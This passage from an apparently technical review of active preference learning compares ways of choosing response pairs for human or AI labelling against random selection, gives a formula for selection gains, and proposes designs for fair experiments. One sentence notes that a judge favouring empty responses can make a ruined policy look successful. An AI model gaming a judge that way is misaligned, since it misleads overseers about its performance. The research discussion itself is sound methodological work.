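$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards, and $V$ adds up $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected. A pair scores highly if training on it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. This resembles D-optimal design with gradients in place of the last layer's features, but without the factor $p(1-p)$. To save memory, the researchers compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all the gradients to the same size, so that the length of a response doesn't distort its score.

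They tested the method on summaries and long answers to questions, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Policies trained with it earned a higher average reward than those trained with random selection or two other active methods, APO and the original version of APL. APO didn't get fresh responses from the updated policy, which may have put it at a disadvantage. By the last round, however, the method was about level with the others for the largest model on summaries, and the researchers note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. APL did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2, so two separate groups have found it unreliable.

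The random baseline in this experiment is as strong as the one in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, but the measurement is weaker. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final policies, on 100 prompts. Lin and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated each experiment, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

In a side experiment in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that was best for one version was the worst for the other. Labels that are useful for the current policy may therefore be less useful for its successor.

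*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* has better statistics and uses human labels, and its random baseline drew from the same recorded comparisons as the active methods. But its experiments with human labels didn't train a policy. The gains were smaller against D-optimal design than against some simpler rules. The paper also simulated 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, where the hard pairs all depended on nearly the same features. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the hard pairs and learned little about the rest, so it did much worse than the other methods.

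Fisher-information selection and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also have positive results, but with reward models in place of human raters.

### Why the results differ

A rough formula helps to compare these experiments. Suppose the true value of a label varies across the pool with standard deviation $s$, and the learner's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with those true values. If both follow normal distributions, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates beats random selection by an average of

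$$\rho\, s\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.8 for 16 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A much larger pool therefore helps only moderately, while poor scores or very similar candidates can remove the benefit altogether.

Poor scores reduce the gain from selection. If scores correlated with the value of a label at 0.36, the best correlation Gleave and Irving found, choosing from 16 comparisons would gain 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for perfect scores. Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble of 100 small networks, which may have given them better scores, but nobody has measured the correlation in both settings.

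*Pool size and diversity.* In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, six people each labelled 100 pairs of recorded routes through a maze, and each method then used 15 of the labels. Within one person's 100 pairs, random selection did slightly better than ensemble disagreement. With all 600 pairs in one pool, the two were almost equal, at 122.5 and 122.6, and selecting by the ensemble's information gain reached only 103.6. The paper attributes this to the small pools, because disagreement consistently beat random selection on the full dataset, which has far more pairs. By the formula above, choosing 15 pairs from 10,000 instead of from 100 would roughly double the advantage. That could make a small benefit visible, but it wouldn't help if the score used to select pairs is unrelated to the value of a label.

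The diversity of the responses probably matters more. Responses from 30 models differ far more than several responses from one policy, which may be why favouring large gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues.

*Strong pretraining.* Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already know most of what they need, so almost any sample of their own responses is enough to adjust their style. In the formula, this means a small $s$. But Melikidze and colleagues found large differences between selection rules with an 8-billion-parameter model, as did Asghari and colleagues with a 9-billion-parameter one, so strong pretraining can't be a sufficient explanation. None of these studies varied pretraining on its own.

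Results depend on whether a study measures policies or reward models. The dataset that was best for policies was the worst for reward models, so a study that reports only policy results can reach the opposite conclusion from one that reports only reward model results. Win rates can also mislead, because a judge that favors empty responses can make a ruined policy look successful.

Active selection has a much more mixed record against random selection with human labels than with simulated raters. A simulated rater usually has one fixed reward function, which the learner can in principle recover. With human labels, Gleave and Irving found no benefit, nor did Zhou and Biyik using a crowd, and the maze test showed almost none. BAL-PM did save labels on summaries of Reddit posts, but only after its designers added a diversity term. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* is the clearest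 success with human labels.

### Evidence about expected loss reduction itself

None of these experiments tested expected loss reduction. They tested selection by disagreement, total uncertainty, large gaps or coverage of the feature space, and none of those scores estimates how a label would change predictions on a reference sample. APL is especially different from expected loss reduction because neither of its two steps measures uncertainty about the reward. So neither APL's failure to beat random selection nor DeltaUCB's success is evidence of whether expected loss reduction would work. The direct evidence is still Mussmann and colleagues' results on images.

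Gleave and Irving's result applies in one respect to expected loss reduction, which relies on the same posterior samples as ensemble variance. An ensemble whose members are too similar would therefore distort its scores as well.

The comparisons also used pools of mostly relevant outputs, so expected loss reduction had few irrelevant ones to avoid. Its advantage over information gain should be largest when the pool contains many irrelevant outputs, such as old response pairs on subjects users no longer ask about.

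Gleave and Irving proposed but didn't run an experiment that would come close. It would repeatedly add the labelled comparison that most improves accuracy on held-out data, to estimate how much any active method could gain on that dataset. This is Roy and McCallum's procedure with the real answers in place of predicted ones. If even this method barely beat random selection, the comparisons would be about equally useful and no practical score could help much.

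The experiment would be more reliable if it used log loss instead of accuracy, since adding one comparison often leaves accuracy unchanged. It should also use a second held-out set for the final evaluation, because choosing among thousands of comparisons by their effect on the first set would overfit to it. The result would still not be a strict upper limit, because a greedy search can miss labels that are useful only together. Retraining a linear layer on a frozen language model would take little enough compute to make the experiment feasible.

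### A fair test

A fair comparison changes only the rule for choosing which responses to label. The random group, or *arm*, should draw responses from the same policy at the same stage of training, and retrain just as often. If one policy writes 16 independent responses to a prompt, two chosen at random are equivalent to two fresh responses, so the larger pool doesn't help or harm the random arm.

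*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a test of choosing training prompts by how much AI judges disagree. One arm trains on the prompts with the most disagreement, and a second trains on an equal number chosen at random from the same pool. A third arm, included as a control, uses prompts whose initial scores match those in the first arm but which are chosen without regard to disagreement. Without this control, an apparent benefit from disagreement could come from training on harder prompts. The pilot results so far compare only the disagreement and random arms.

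The most informative arm to add to a test of expected loss reduction would be information gain calculated from the same posterior samples. Any difference between the two arms would then come from the reference sample, not from a better ensemble. Researchers should run the experiment with both a well-matched pool and a pool full of irrelevant pairs.

Comparing methods on the same number of labels is unfair if one uses far more computing time. A simple correction is to give each arm the same amount of money for labels and computing combined. At the prices used above for APL, the random arm would get 83 AI labels for every 64 in the active arm. With human labels, it would get less than one extra label for every 64.

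Such a test is expensive with human raters because each run trains a different policy and so needs its own labels. With two arms, ten runs per arm and 5,000 labels per run, the labels would cost $100,000 at a dollar each. Researchers could reduce the cost by testing reward models first. If raters labelled 20,000 pairs from one version of the policy, for $20,000, every method could select 2,000 of those pairs in as many runs as necessary without new labels. Only methods that beat random selection there would go on to the policy experiment with fresh labels.

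The number of runs matters as much as the number of labels. If the standard deviation of win rates between runs is 0.03, which is typical of the stable cases in Oh and colleagues' results, three runs per arm can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.07 or more. Twenty runs would lower that to about 0.02.

The results should include separate figures for the reward model and the policy. Those for the reward model should be log loss and accuracy on randomly chosen comparisons not used for training or selection. Those for the policy should include ratings from people who did not supply the training labels and a check, such as benchmark accuracy, that would reveal a collapse.
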